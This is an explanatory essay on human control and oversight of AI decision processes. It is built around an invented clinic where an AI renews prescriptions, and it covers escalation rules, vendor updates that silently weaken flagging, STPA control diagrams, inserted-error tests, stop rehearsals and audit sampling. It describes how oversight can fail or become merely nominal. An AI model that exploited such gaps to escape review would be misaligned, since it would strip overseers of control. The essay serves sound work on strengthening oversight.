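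To tell which kind of agreement the Oversight Committee gave, we would need to know whether its members could tell a good explanation from a bad one. Suppose Safer-4 had negotiated the opposite treaty and defended it just as patiently. If the committee would have approved that treaty too, its approval did not affect which treaty the country got. The story suggests the committee would have approved it, since it describes Safer-4 as far smarter and wiser than the members. But if the members could have followed the reasoning and found the flaw in a bad treaty, they were persuaded, and people who change their minds for reasons they can check haven't given up control.

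Many real cases fall in between. The draft's small-scale example is a programmer who accepts whatever the AI suggests unless he can tell in two seconds that it is insane. He has some control over absurd suggestions, but almost none over subtle mistakes.

One commenter on the draft proposed another category, "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI's briefings. This president has the same problem as the councillor. Another commenter objected that both kinds of handoff are too vague for anyone to say when one has happened. This is a fair criticism of the terms, because the draft treats handoff as a matter of degree but labels it as a single event. What the committee would have done with a bad treaty is at least a definite question, though it may be hard to answer.

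### What the power over each step is good for

The physician's power to change individual decisions is still useful. The clinic's AI proposes refusing any request that comes more than a week early, because patients who run out early may be taking too much. A woman with asthma asks for a new inhaler three weeks early because someone stole the bag containing hers. The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't fit her case. The physician reads her message and overrides the refusal, and the woman gets her inhaler that afternoon. The director could rewrite the rule, but she doesn't know about this patient.

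Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people will judge single or unusual cases better than AI systems, and the criticism that there is little evidence that people and systems reliably decide better together. The woman with asthma needs only one person who can read her explanation and act on it. Without such a person, patients whom the rules don't fit would have to wait until somebody changed the rules.

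His overrides can also be used to check the rule. One override doesn't prove much, but if he overrides 30 early refusals in a month and 25 of them are for lost or stolen inhalers, the rule probably needs an exception for inhalers. Someone has to count the overrides and report the number to the director, and she has to act on it. Until she does, patients with stolen inhalers will keep getting the same proposed refusal, and the physician will have 36 seconds each time to notice why it is wrong.

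## What is control over the whole distribution of tasks?

Unlike the physician, the medical director can write an exception for stolen inhalers, and the AI will then treat every such request differently. Her power covers both the division of labour and the range of cases.

### Six levers

| Lever | What it decides | An example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Division of steps | Which steps the AI does and which people do | A nurse takes the history of anyone over 80 |
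| Entry | Which cases the process accepts | Patients who want opioids must book an appointment |
| Error costs and thresholds | How much each kind of mistake matters, and how much risk is acceptable | A kidney test may be no more than six months old |
| Escalation rule | Which cases go to a person and which the AI finishes alone | The physician sees every request that involves a drug interaction |
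| Updates | When the software changes, and who has to agree | Staff try each new version on last month's requests first |
| Stopping | When people switch the process off | Two serious errors in a week are enough |

Makers of automated cars already limit which situations the AI handles. They specify an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic in which the car may drive itself, and a human driver is responsible outside it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a wider "moral operational design domain" that also includes values and social norms. Even if the clinic's AI handled opioid requests accurately, the director might exclude them because she thinks a patient at risk of addiction should talk to a person.

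Writers on autonomous weapons have turned such choices into general policies. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed. Under "boxed autonomy" a human confines the system to an operational box. Under "denied autonomy" a human controls every critical event, and under "supervised autonomy" humans watch the system at all times and intervene when required. *Human-controllable AI* recommends dividing the work by risk. The AI may decide low-risk routine tasks alone, propose decisions under supervision at moderate risk, and only support a human decision-maker at high risk. This leaves the most important choice to whoever classifies the risks, because if the clinic lists blood-pressure renewals as low risk, nobody will review them.

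Performing a step doesn't by itself give someone any of these levers. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) makes a similar point about one person thinking with an AI. Ru's purely theoretical framework distinguishes executing an operation from governing the activity, which includes setting the goals and criteria, choosing the next step and deciding when to stop.

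### From one request to a rule for many

The physician's powers and the director's fit on a single scale. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) sorts interventions in AI decisions into six levels. Herrmann uses "intervention" to mean a temporary exception, after which the AI carries on as before. The clinic examples below are invented.

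| Level | What the person does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a decision until new information arrives or a deadline passes | Holds one renewal until a blood test comes back |
| 2 | Rejects or modifies the decision in the current case | Lowers one patient's dose |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the current case | Accepts one kidney test that is a week too old |
| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect on the current case | Alters the age limit to see whether the AI would still refuse |
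| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case | Holds all renewals of one drug until its maker answers a safety question |
| 6 | Influences several interdependent cases and watches for side effects | Holds that drug and checks what happens to requests for its substitutes |

At level 5, the intervention first extends beyond a single case, to patients who haven't yet sent a request. Herrmann ordered the levels by mental effort, not to show this shift, reasoning that a person has to plan more when the effects lie further in the future or spread to other cases. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions, and did not test them.

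Even level 5 is temporary. Herrmann calls a permanent change "reconfiguration" and illustrates the difference with an office coffee machine. Someone who turns a knob to get more water in one cup has intervened, and the next person still gets the usual coffee. If the knob changes the amount for everyone from then on, that person has reconfigured the machine. The exception for stolen inhalers is also a reconfiguration.

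Repeated interventions are a reason to reconfigure the system. Herrmann describes truck drivers whose brake assistant reacts when cars merge closely in front of them. Some drivers turn it off and forget to turn it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would be safer, but if drivers pressed it at every motorway entrance, the system would need a permanent change. Herrmann holds that people must make the final decision about such a change, and that those who intervene often should help make that decision.

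The same comparison shows a weakness in the stopping lever. People avoid using an emergency stop when restarting the system is slow and expensive. If switching off the clinic's AI left 200 patients a day without an answer, the staff might tolerate many problems before doing so. The director would have more effective control over stopping if she could suspend the AI for one drug or send one day's requests to a nurse.

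### Repeatable success

A lever gives control only if pulling it brings about what the person wants. In *The contours of control*, the philosopher Shepherd (2013) imagines Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his intention caused the swing, but he had almost no control, because he would probably have missed if the ball had come in one mile an hour faster or an inch higher.

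Shepherd defines a person's control over an intention as the rate at which they would succeed if they tried to carry it out across a large and well-selected set of circumstances. If Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye and hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times, his control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close counts as success. Shepherd also separates narrow control, which holds the surroundings constant, from wide control, which varies them. A pub player who does well with his own darts on his own board may have high narrow control but low wide control, because he does badly everywhere else.

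Shepherd's account is about individual agents, but it can also apply to the director's goals. Suppose she wants no more than 15 wrong renewals to go out in any week. In ordinary weeks, when the average is 10, she will succeed about 95% of the time. In flu season, when the physician has less time per request and the average rises to 15, she will succeed only about 57% of the time. Her control is therefore good in ordinary weeks but much weaker across a wider range of conditions that includes flu season.

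The measure depends on who picks the circumstances. Shepherd calls a set of circumstances well selected if it gives an interesting measure of the person's control, and many different sets could meet that standard. For example, a clinic could make itself look well controlled by counting only quiet weeks.

The process might also do well for weeks without the director's intentions having any effect. Shepherd counts a success only if the person's intention helps to cause it, and we couldn't learn this by counting errors. We would have to ask what the process would do if the director wanted something different.

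### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts with autonomous weapons and asks what it takes for humans to stay in control of a system that acts on its own. It argues that being "in the loop" is not sufficient, because a person may be able to influence some parts of the causal chain but not others that matter more morally. It proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

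The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different if the facts had been different. A thermometer tracks temperature in this way because its mercury would be lower if the room were colder.

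A system can give the right answers and still fail to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, if patients with complicated problems had written long messages in the clinic's training records, its AI might learn to flag long messages. It might then do well until it missed a dangerous drug interaction because the patient had written only "same again please".

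For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons the system tracks can be any human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They may be a designer's or a legislator's, so the clinic's process could meet this condition while going against the physician's wishes. The process could also meet the condition while serving bad ends, because meaningful control is, in their view, necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

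This leaves a problem with companies that supply AI. If the clinic's vendor reduces the number of flags because its customers find them annoying, the software responds faithfully to the vendor's motive. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in favour of an action, and that an account of control based on the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic. On that view, responding to the vendor's motive isn't enough, though people may still disagree about which reasons count.

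The second condition, *tracing*, requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person in its design or operation who has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver who can't control the car when it crashes but chose to drink earlier, knowing that she would drive. If the director adopts an escalation rule that she doesn't understand, nobody at the clinic meets this condition for that rule, though an engineer at the vendor might.

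### Following the instruction, missing the purpose

The reasons that a system should track may be close to an action or far from it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) developed the tracking condition for cars that can drive in either a manual or an automated mode. Baum and colleagues explain the resulting distinction between proximal reasons, which are immediate and narrow, such as a reason to brake now, and distal reasons, which are broader and more remote, such as plans, values and professional norms. A self-driving car can slow down, merge and yield to pedestrians exactly when it should, and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Calvert uses distal reasons to describe why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons to describe how it applies one.

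The clinic's director requires a kidney test from the past six months before the AI renews a certain drug, because the drug can be dangerous for patients with failing kidneys. One patient's test is five months old and shows that his kidneys are failing. If the AI checks only the date, it will follow her instruction and renew the drug. It will have responded to her immediate reason, which was to have a recent test on file, but not to her purpose, which was to keep the drug away from patients like him.

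A new nurse would probably not make this mistake. Baum and colleagues point out that human employees learn distal reasons through training and from the people around them, and that a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. Because none of these channels is reliable with an AI agent, Baum and colleagues conclude that the person in charge has to state the purposes beforehand, in a form the AI can follow and she can later inspect. At the clinic, that would mean a rule about test results as well as dates.

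No director can foresee every such gap. The physician would spot the failing kidneys at once if he read the request, so his control depends a lot on which requests reach him.

### When to send a case to a person

Under a simple rule from decision theory, a process should send a case to a person when the expected loss from the AI is greater than the expected loss from the person plus the cost of the person's time.

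Suppose that a wrong renewal does £*L* of harm and that the AI proposes one with probability *p*. If the AI finishes the case alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If a physician spends six minutes on the request, he catches 90% of errors and introduces none, so the expected loss falls to 0.1*pL*, but his time costs the clinic £12. The request should therefore go to him if *pL* > 0.1*pL* + 12, or *p* > 13.33/*L*.

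Suppose the week's 1,000 requests fall into three groups. Each request in the first group of 100 has a 16% chance of an error, each in the second group of 300 has a 1% chance, and each of the other 600 has a 1 in 600 chance. The expected numbers of errors are 16, 3 and 1, or 20 in all. The table applies the rule with four values for the harm.

| Harm assigned to a wrong renewal | Chance of error above which the physician sees the request | Requests he sees | Hours he needs |
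|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 26.7% | 0 | 0 |
| £1,000 | 1.33% | 100 | 10 |
| £2,000 | 0.67% | 400 | 40 |
| £10,000 | 0.13% | 1,000 | 100 |

The patients, the AI and the physician are the same in every row. Somebody chooses one number, and that number determines whether the physician sees all, some or none of the requests. A patient might choose a much higher number than the clinic's accountant would.

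If the clinic has only ten hours of the physician's time, he will see the 100 requests where his attention does the most good. Which requests those are depends on the relative sizes of the losses, not their absolute sizes. If the director counts a wrong opioid renewal as ten times worse than a wrong inhaler renewal, opioid requests will move up the queue. If she counts the harm of a wrong refusal as zero, the request from the woman whose inhaler was stolen will never reach him, however sure the software is that refusing her would be a mistake.

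The probabilities also affect where cases go. The rule works only if the 16% and the 1% are roughly right, and those estimates usually come from the software.

### A hundred flagged requests

With the harm at £1,000, the AI flags 100 requests a week for the physician and finishes the other 900 alone. He spends the same ten hours as before, but has six minutes per request instead of 36 seconds. The flagged requests contain 16 of the 20 errors (80%), and he catches 90% of those, or 14.4. The 1.6 he misses and the 4 in requests he never sees add up to 5.6 wrong renewals a week, compared with 10 when he skimmed everything.

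The director has cut the errors by nearly half without improving the AI or paying for more hours. The process is now safer, even though the physician can no longer change 900 of the 1,000 orders. In the usual terms, he was "in the loop" for every order and is now "out of the loop" for those 900.

The result depends on *q*, the share of the errors that are in the flagged requests. Skimming catches 10 errors and the new plan catches 20 × *q* × 0.9, so the two are equal when *q* is about 56%. Below that, the clinic would do better to have him skim everything.

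### When the vendor sets the flags

Suppose the vendor, not the director, decides what the AI flags. An overnight update makes the AI flag the requests it answers with the least confidence, but it makes many of its mistakes with complete confidence, so the flagged requests now contain 40% of the errors instead of 80%.

The physician still receives 100 requests, spends six minutes on each and catches 90% of the errors in them. He corrects 7.2 errors a week, down from 14.4, and 12.8 wrong renewals go out, more than when he skimmed. He can't see this from his screen. Since he is finding half as many mistakes, he and the director might well conclude that the AI has improved. The errors he no longer sees are in the 900 requests that nobody reads, and the director would find them only by having someone check a sample.

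The vendor controls which 100 cases reach the physician, who controls the review step in those cases. The director can still decide which drugs the clinic handles, how many hours it pays for and when to switch the system off. She also controls escalation if she can see the rule that flags cases, test a new version before it goes live, and reject it or substitute her own. The vendor is then only drafting rules for her approval. If she can only accept the update or end the contract, she is in much the same position as a physician whose screen has two buttons, "send" and "stop".

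To test the tracking condition, suppose the director came to believe that missed drug interactions matter ten times as much as any other error. If the escalation rule would still flag the same cases, it isn't tracking her reasons.

Giving her a setting to adjust might not be enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system in which an AI scores video interviews by correlating candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice with personal traits. The developers trained it on interviews and performance reviews of the employer's current staff. The employer sets the passing score but isn't told how the AI computes the scores. The employer can raise the passing score to let fewer people through, but can't tell what sort of people get through. A director with a slider marked "more flags" and "fewer flags" would have the same difficulty.

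### Reviews within one long task

Flags help a reviewer choose which of many cases to look at, but with a single long case, the reviewer has to choose when to look. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) considers an AI agent that builds something in stages, such as a report in ten parts, while a person has time for only a few reviews. Under the paper's assumptions, the best schedule has gaps between reviews that stay the same or get longer, so the person looks at least as often near the start as later on.

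In Luo and Ding's model, the error in new work grows with the number of stages since the last review. Each review cuts the error in the unreviewed work by a fixed proportion, but reviews take more effort as the draft gets longer. With ten stages and three reviews that each halve the error, their scheduling algorithm puts the reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9 if reading takes almost no effort. If the effort of reading one stage of the draft counts for 0.6 times as much as the error that each further stage of drift adds, the reviews move to stages 1, 4 and 8. If the effort of reading rises steeply enough, they come after stages 1, 2 and 3.

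In Luo and Ding's theorem, the gaps before each review are uneven because reading takes effort and the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. Luo and Ding suggest that early feedback is valuable because it quickly narrows down what the AI might produce. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the uneven gaps, since they also show that if reading took no effort, the gaps would differ by at most one stage. If the reviewer read only the new parts, the total amount of reading would depend only on where the last review fell, and nearly equal gaps would again be best. The principle is therefore better suited to a report whose parts have to fit together than to a series of separate items.

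Luo and Ding report that experiments on two tasks, writing literature reviews and building web pages, support the principle. In the literature task, which used 40 machine-learning papers, one language model did the writing, and another stood in for the human reviewer and also judged quality. They measured the effort of reviewing a draft by its length. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about people, who get tired and may read a tenth draft less carefully than a first.

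A prescription renewal is too short a task for this to matter. But if the director had an AI agent rewrite all of the clinic's drug protocols, she might be wise to read the first one closely before the agent started on the rest.

### The patient whose request nobody read

One objection to controlling a process this way is that it neglects the individual. A patient harmed by one of the 900 unread requests might reasonably say that nobody made a decision about her, and the weekly average would be little comfort to her.

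Part of the answer is that skimming failed individual patients too, and more of them. Ten patients a week received a wrong renewal that a physician had signed after 36 seconds. The 4.4 patients a week whom the flags protect are also individuals, even though nobody can name them.

But the total doesn't show which patients bear the remaining errors. Suppose the four errors outside the flags all involve patients who answer the AI's questions very briefly because English isn't their first language, so the software doesn't flag their requests. The physician would have caught perhaps two of these errors when he skimmed every request, but now he catches none. The clinic has become safer overall but more dangerous for these patients, and a director who looks only at the total won't know.

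She could use the same levers to address this, either by having the AI flag every very short history or by keeping ten of the physician's 100 places for patients who ask for a person. Even if those ten requests contained no errors, and the flagged requests they displaced carried the usual 16% risk, about 7 wrong renewals would go out each week, still fewer than 10. The woman with the stolen inhaler could also explain her situation to a person.

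Some people would reject any such calculation for certain decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a human being lives or dies. They also describe a disagreement about what control over weapons requires. Roorda holds that following NATO's targeting procedures, with proper planning beforehand, can preserve human control. Others, including Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. No error rate could refute Asaro's position. Someone who holds the same position about a medical decision should want the director to have a person make that decision, which she can do by changing the division of steps.

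### Is it only oversight?

Another objection is that the director merely oversees the process. She never touches a case, and real control belongs to whoever acts on one.

Engineers have long used "control" more broadly. Baum and colleagues recall that the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided "supervisory control" into five functions: planning the task, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the machine is working. Calvert similarly reports Ekelhof's argument that control over a weapon can be spread across a military organisation and needn't involve a direct link to the weapon.

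Rules like the director's limit on kidney tests also count as control under Manheim and Homewood's definition. When she changes the escalation rule on Friday, different patients get six minutes of a physician's time on Monday. A change with an effect that large seems to count as control at least as much as a correction to a single dose.

Baum and colleagues call this kind of rule-setting "oversight", but they mean something that causally influences what the system does. They see it as an addition to case-by-case intervention, because the escalation conditions a person sets beforehand determine when somebody will step in.

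The objection does apply to a director who has no such influence. If she receives a monthly report but can't change the flags or say what triggers them, she is only watching. It also applies, to a lesser degree, to a director who wrote good rules two years ago and hasn't looked since. The clinic's patients and software will have changed in that time, so she no longer knows how her rules affect each case, though they still affect every one.

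## How can you find out who controls a given process?

Asking who controls a process, or reading the organisation's own description of it, can give the wrong answer, as it would have for Poland's employment service between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, which affected how much support they got, and advisers had the authority to override it. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and suggests checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes.

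At the renewal clinic, the AI now flags 100 of the week's 1,000 requests, and the physician spends six minutes on each. The AI finishes the other 900 alone. The medical director wrote the escalation policy, so she believes she decides which requests the AI flags. To find out whether she is right, the clinic can diagram its process, write down who is supposed to control each part, and test whether they do.

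### Draw the commands and the feedback

Safety engineers diagram who controls what as part of a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and sets the system's boundary, draws the diagram, lists the commands that could be dangerous, and works out how each might come about.

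The handbook recommends drawing the boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind, so the wind is outside the boundary. This advice is a little circular for our purposes, because it assumes we already know who has some control. It is safer to start with everyone who could change what happens to next week's requests, which at the clinic includes the vendor.

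In the diagram, each controller sits above whatever it controls. Arrows pointing down are commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback, which the controller uses to keep its picture of the situation up to date. The clinic's diagram would have these arrows:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands (down) | Feedback (up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The AI | Updates | Usage data, customers' complaints |
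| Medical director | The AI and the staff | Rules, working hours, orders to stop | Weekly counts of flags and corrections |
| Physician | Orders for the 100 flagged requests | Sign, edit, reject | Histories, test results, the AI's proposals |
| AI | Orders for the other 900 requests | Send, refuse | Patients' answers, test results |

Some flaws are visible before any testing. The director commands the AI, which finishes 900 requests a week, but she gets no feedback about how those requests turn out. The physician sees the AI's mistakes but has no command to change its rules. The vendor and the director both command the AI, so a vendor update could undo one of the director's settings without either noticing. The handbook mentions all these kinds of flaw.

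It can be hard to tell a command from feedback. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the handbook counts the declaration as feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control and don't manage the airspace. Similarly, a patient who reports dizziness may cause the AI to flag her request, but she doesn't control the flags. The handbook identifies control by decisions made to achieve a goal, usually combined with authority and supervision. It also warns that commands aren't always obeyed, so the diagram can only show who is meant to control what.

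Mistakes about who controls whom matter here because that is what we want to find out. The handbook tells beginners that such mistakes rarely matter much. That is true when the aim is to find dangers, because an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will find the same dangers at the next step.

### When advice becomes a command

An AI system that only gives advice can still be a controller. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a system under development in the Netherlands that warns clinicians when a premature infant is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The paper treats the system as a controller if the hospital requires physicians to use it, because its output then constrains what they decide. This holds even though the warning looks like feedback and a clinician makes the final decision.

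At the clinic, the AI's proposal is feedback as long as the physician can freely reject it. If the director orders him to accept every proposal he can't refute in writing, the same proposal becomes a command. The AI could command him only because of the director's order, so she belongs above both of them in the diagram.

People outside the organisation can help with the drawing. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess who is eligible for welfare benefits. Eight participants from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices helped to map the system. Their contributions revealed possible hazards that the city's public register of algorithms didn't, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The study was small and didn't measure how often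 these problems occurred. Even so, the clinic might benefit from inviting a pharmacist and a few patients.

### Write down who is supposed to control what

The next job is to record, for each step, who proposes an outcome, who selects it, who sees it, and who can change it in what time. The director and her staff might fill in the record like this:

| Step | Proposes | Selects | Sees it before the order goes out | Can change it |
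|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | AI | AI | The physician, for flagged requests | The physician, within his six minutes |
| Choosing which requests to flag | AI | AI, under the director's policy | Nobody | The director, by the next morning |
| Deciding a flagged request | AI | Physician | Physician | The physician, until he signs |
| Deciding an unflagged request | AI | AI | Nobody | Staff, until the pharmacy fills the order about four hours later |

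The times matter because a command can come too late. STPA treats a command as unsafe if giving it or not giving it causes danger, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing and duration problems could be especially hard to overcome when an AI system works faster than the people who control it. A nurse who notices a dangerous renewal after five hours can still phone the patient but can no longer cancel the order.

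The clinic also needs a record for each of the director's levers, such as the escalation rule and the power to stop. Each record should list who can use the lever, whose consent they need, how soon the change takes effect and when somebody last used it. A person can have an impressive title without having any lever. In 2020 an algorithm from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

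Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who controls a process. It covers who monitors, assesses risks, decides and intervenes, and it separates correcting single outputs from changing the system and from enforcing regulations. When they tried it on a hiring process, they found that two people formally shared the job of overseeing the AI, which created a risk that neither would take responsibility.

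### Insert errors whose answers you know

To test the physician's control, staff can invent a patient, agree on the right decision, add a request with a wrong proposal to the flagged requests, and send any resulting order to a dummy pharmacy. They then check whether the physician corrects the proposal and whether the dummy pharmacy receives the corrected order. If his screen shows the correction but the pharmacy receives the original order, he noticed the error but lacked the power to correct it.

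Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, which superimposes pictures of guns or explosives on X-ray images of real luggage and notifies screeners as soon as they spot one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Hundl, Neuman and colleagues describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019) how a laboratory in Houston goes further by putting mock cases into its normal casework without staff knowing. This lets the laboratory test its whole quality system as well as individual analysts.

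Inserting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of how often the physician catches them. Suppose the clinic inserts two a week for ten weeks and he corrects 18 of the 20. His estimated catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so he might miss anywhere from about 1% of errors to almost a third.

The errors should include omissions as well as incorrect information. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, says omissions may be especially hard to identify because the clinician has to recognise what isn't there. If the test contained only absurd doses, the clinic would learn little about whether the physician notices when a second doctor's prescriptions are missing.

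Inserting too many errors can also make a reviewer look better than he is, because people tend to miss things that rarely occur. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%. About 16% of the clinic's flagged requests already contain errors, so adding two a week hardly changes how often the physician sees one. If he were still skimming all 1,000 requests, adding 20 errors in one week would double the number he saw.

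The clinic can test the flags too. Staff could write 100 requests that they know the AI gets wrong and run them through a copy of the software after every update. If the AI flagged 80 of them before an update and flags 40 after it, the director learns right away that the escalation rule has changed. She shouldn't assume that the AI flags 80% of real errors, because real errors may be harder to spot than the invented ones. She should also keep the requests away from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the software to them.

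### Change an instruction and see what follows

Inserting errors can't show whether the director controls the rules, because the AI might be following a sensible rule that she can't change. To find out, she has to ask for something different.

She could shorten the limit on kidney tests from six months to three and run the software on a copy of last month's 4,000 requests. Beforehand, her staff look up which requests the change should affect and find 40. They should also run the copy twice with the old limit, because some AI systems give different answers to the same input. Suppose 6 proposals differ between those two runs. If the new limit changes all 40 of the predicted proposals and about 6 others, the software is following her instruction. If it changes only 25 of the 40, something other than the limit is determining the remaining 15.

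Next she tests whether the escalation rule tracks her reasons, by telling the AI to treat a missed drug interaction as ten times as harmful as any other error. If it still flags exactly the same requests, her change to the setting had no effect, so she doesn't control the rule in the way she thought.

Trying the new rule on a copy of the software leaves out the staff. For example, a nurse who checks test results by hand when the system is down might keep using the old limit out of habit. The director therefore also has to apply the new rule to real requests for a week and check the resulting orders.

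### Rehearse a stop

It is hard to judge a stop button until somebody has pressed it. At 10:00 one day, the clinic's director tells the staff to switch off the AI. They have to find the person with the password, and the AI keeps processing requests until 10:40. The clinic receives about 25 requests an hour, so roughly 17 have gone through. The staff then try to recall those orders before the pharmacy fills them.

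Then they have to do the work themselves. Even at six minutes a request, one physician can handle only 80 requests in an eight-hour day, but 200 arrive each day. After three days, 360 would be waiting. The director can stop the AI in 40 minutes, but she can't keep it off for long unless she finds more staff.

In the *STPA Handbook*'s example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, the crew has to monitor the braking, disable the automatic controller if it malfunctions, and then brake by hand. Working manually takes practice, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, recommends scheduling regular work without the AI and measuring how many inserted faults reviewers catch on their own.

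The rehearsal should also cover a partial stop. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions, then informs the hospital's digital team and reports to the vendor. The staff should note who can turn the system back on. If the vendor can restart it remotely, the director's order to stop holds only while the vendor follows it.

### Why an override rate proves little

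Measuring an override rate, the share of the AI's proposals that staff reject or change, is much easier than running any of these tests, but very different processes can have the same rate.

Suppose a physician at each of two clinics reviews 1,000 AI proposals. At the first clinic, the AI makes 11 errors and the physician catches 90% of them, so he overrides about 10 proposals. At the second, the AI makes 50 errors and the physician catches only 20%, so he also overrides 10. Both clinics report an override rate of about 1%, but the first lets through about one wrong order and the second lets through 40.

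If *e* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the physician catches, the override rate is *e* × *c*, so you can't work out *e* and *c* from the override rate alone. If he also changes a share *f* of the correct proposals, the rate becomes *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A physician who changed one proposal in every hundred at random would have the same 1% rate as the other two.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which cites the audit, says this raises questions about how genuine the officers' own judgement was. The figure is a reason to look further, but officers would follow 95% of recommendations if the algorithm was wrong 5% of the time and they caught every error, or if it was wrong 25% of the time and they caught a fifth of the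 errors.

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* usefully proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If an audit finds that the AI errs in 2% of cases and the physician overrides 1%, he is catching at most half of the errors. The paper also claims that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing, which is too strong when errors are very rare.

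Recording the stage at which each error was found also helps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether they discovered a defect during review, after review or once the product was in use. Suppose that in one month the clinic's physician finds 58 errors, patients report three, and an audit of 200 of the 3,600 unflagged requests finds one. The audit result suggests about 18 errors among all the unflagged requests, though the true number could be anywhere from one to about 100. The counts therefore don't show that the physician caught 58 of 62 errors.

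### What an audit sample can show

For an audit sample, someone draws requests at random and checks each one in full, preferably before seeing the AI's decision. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* sampled requests were decided correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the auditor finds no errors in a sample of size *n*. The 95% upper limit is the error rate *p* at which a sample of that size would contain no errors only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

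The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows the results of both formulas for a weekly audit of 50 requests and for the totals after 4 and 12 weeks.

| Requests audited | Upper limit if none is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 0.5% are wrong | Chance if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 63% | 98% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 95% | Almost 100% |

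A weekly audit of 50 requests takes five hours at six minutes each. If the auditor draws them from the 900 unflagged requests and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is still 6%, which allows for 54 wrong decisions. Twelve clean weeks would be much better evidence, but only if the process stayed the same throughout. If the vendor updated the software in week six, the director has two smaller samples, one from before the update and one from after.

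An audit is also slow to detect change. When the AI's flags work as the director intended, 4 of the 900 unflagged requests are wrong. If an update makes the flags worse and that number rises to 12, the chance that a weekly audit of 50 finds an error rises from about 20% to about 50%. Whether she found one error or none, the director could infer little about whether the flags had become worse. She would detect the change much sooner by running the 100 invented requests again.

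The audit is much more likely to find errors if somebody has an idea where to look. Suppose all four errors are among 45 patients with very short histories. A random 50 of the 900 would include only two or three of them. If the auditor instead checks 25 of the 45, he or she has a 97% chance of finding at least one error. The EDPS likewise recommends samples that can reveal different effects on different groups. It also points out that an audit comes after the decision, so a patient in the sample may already have taken the wrong drug.

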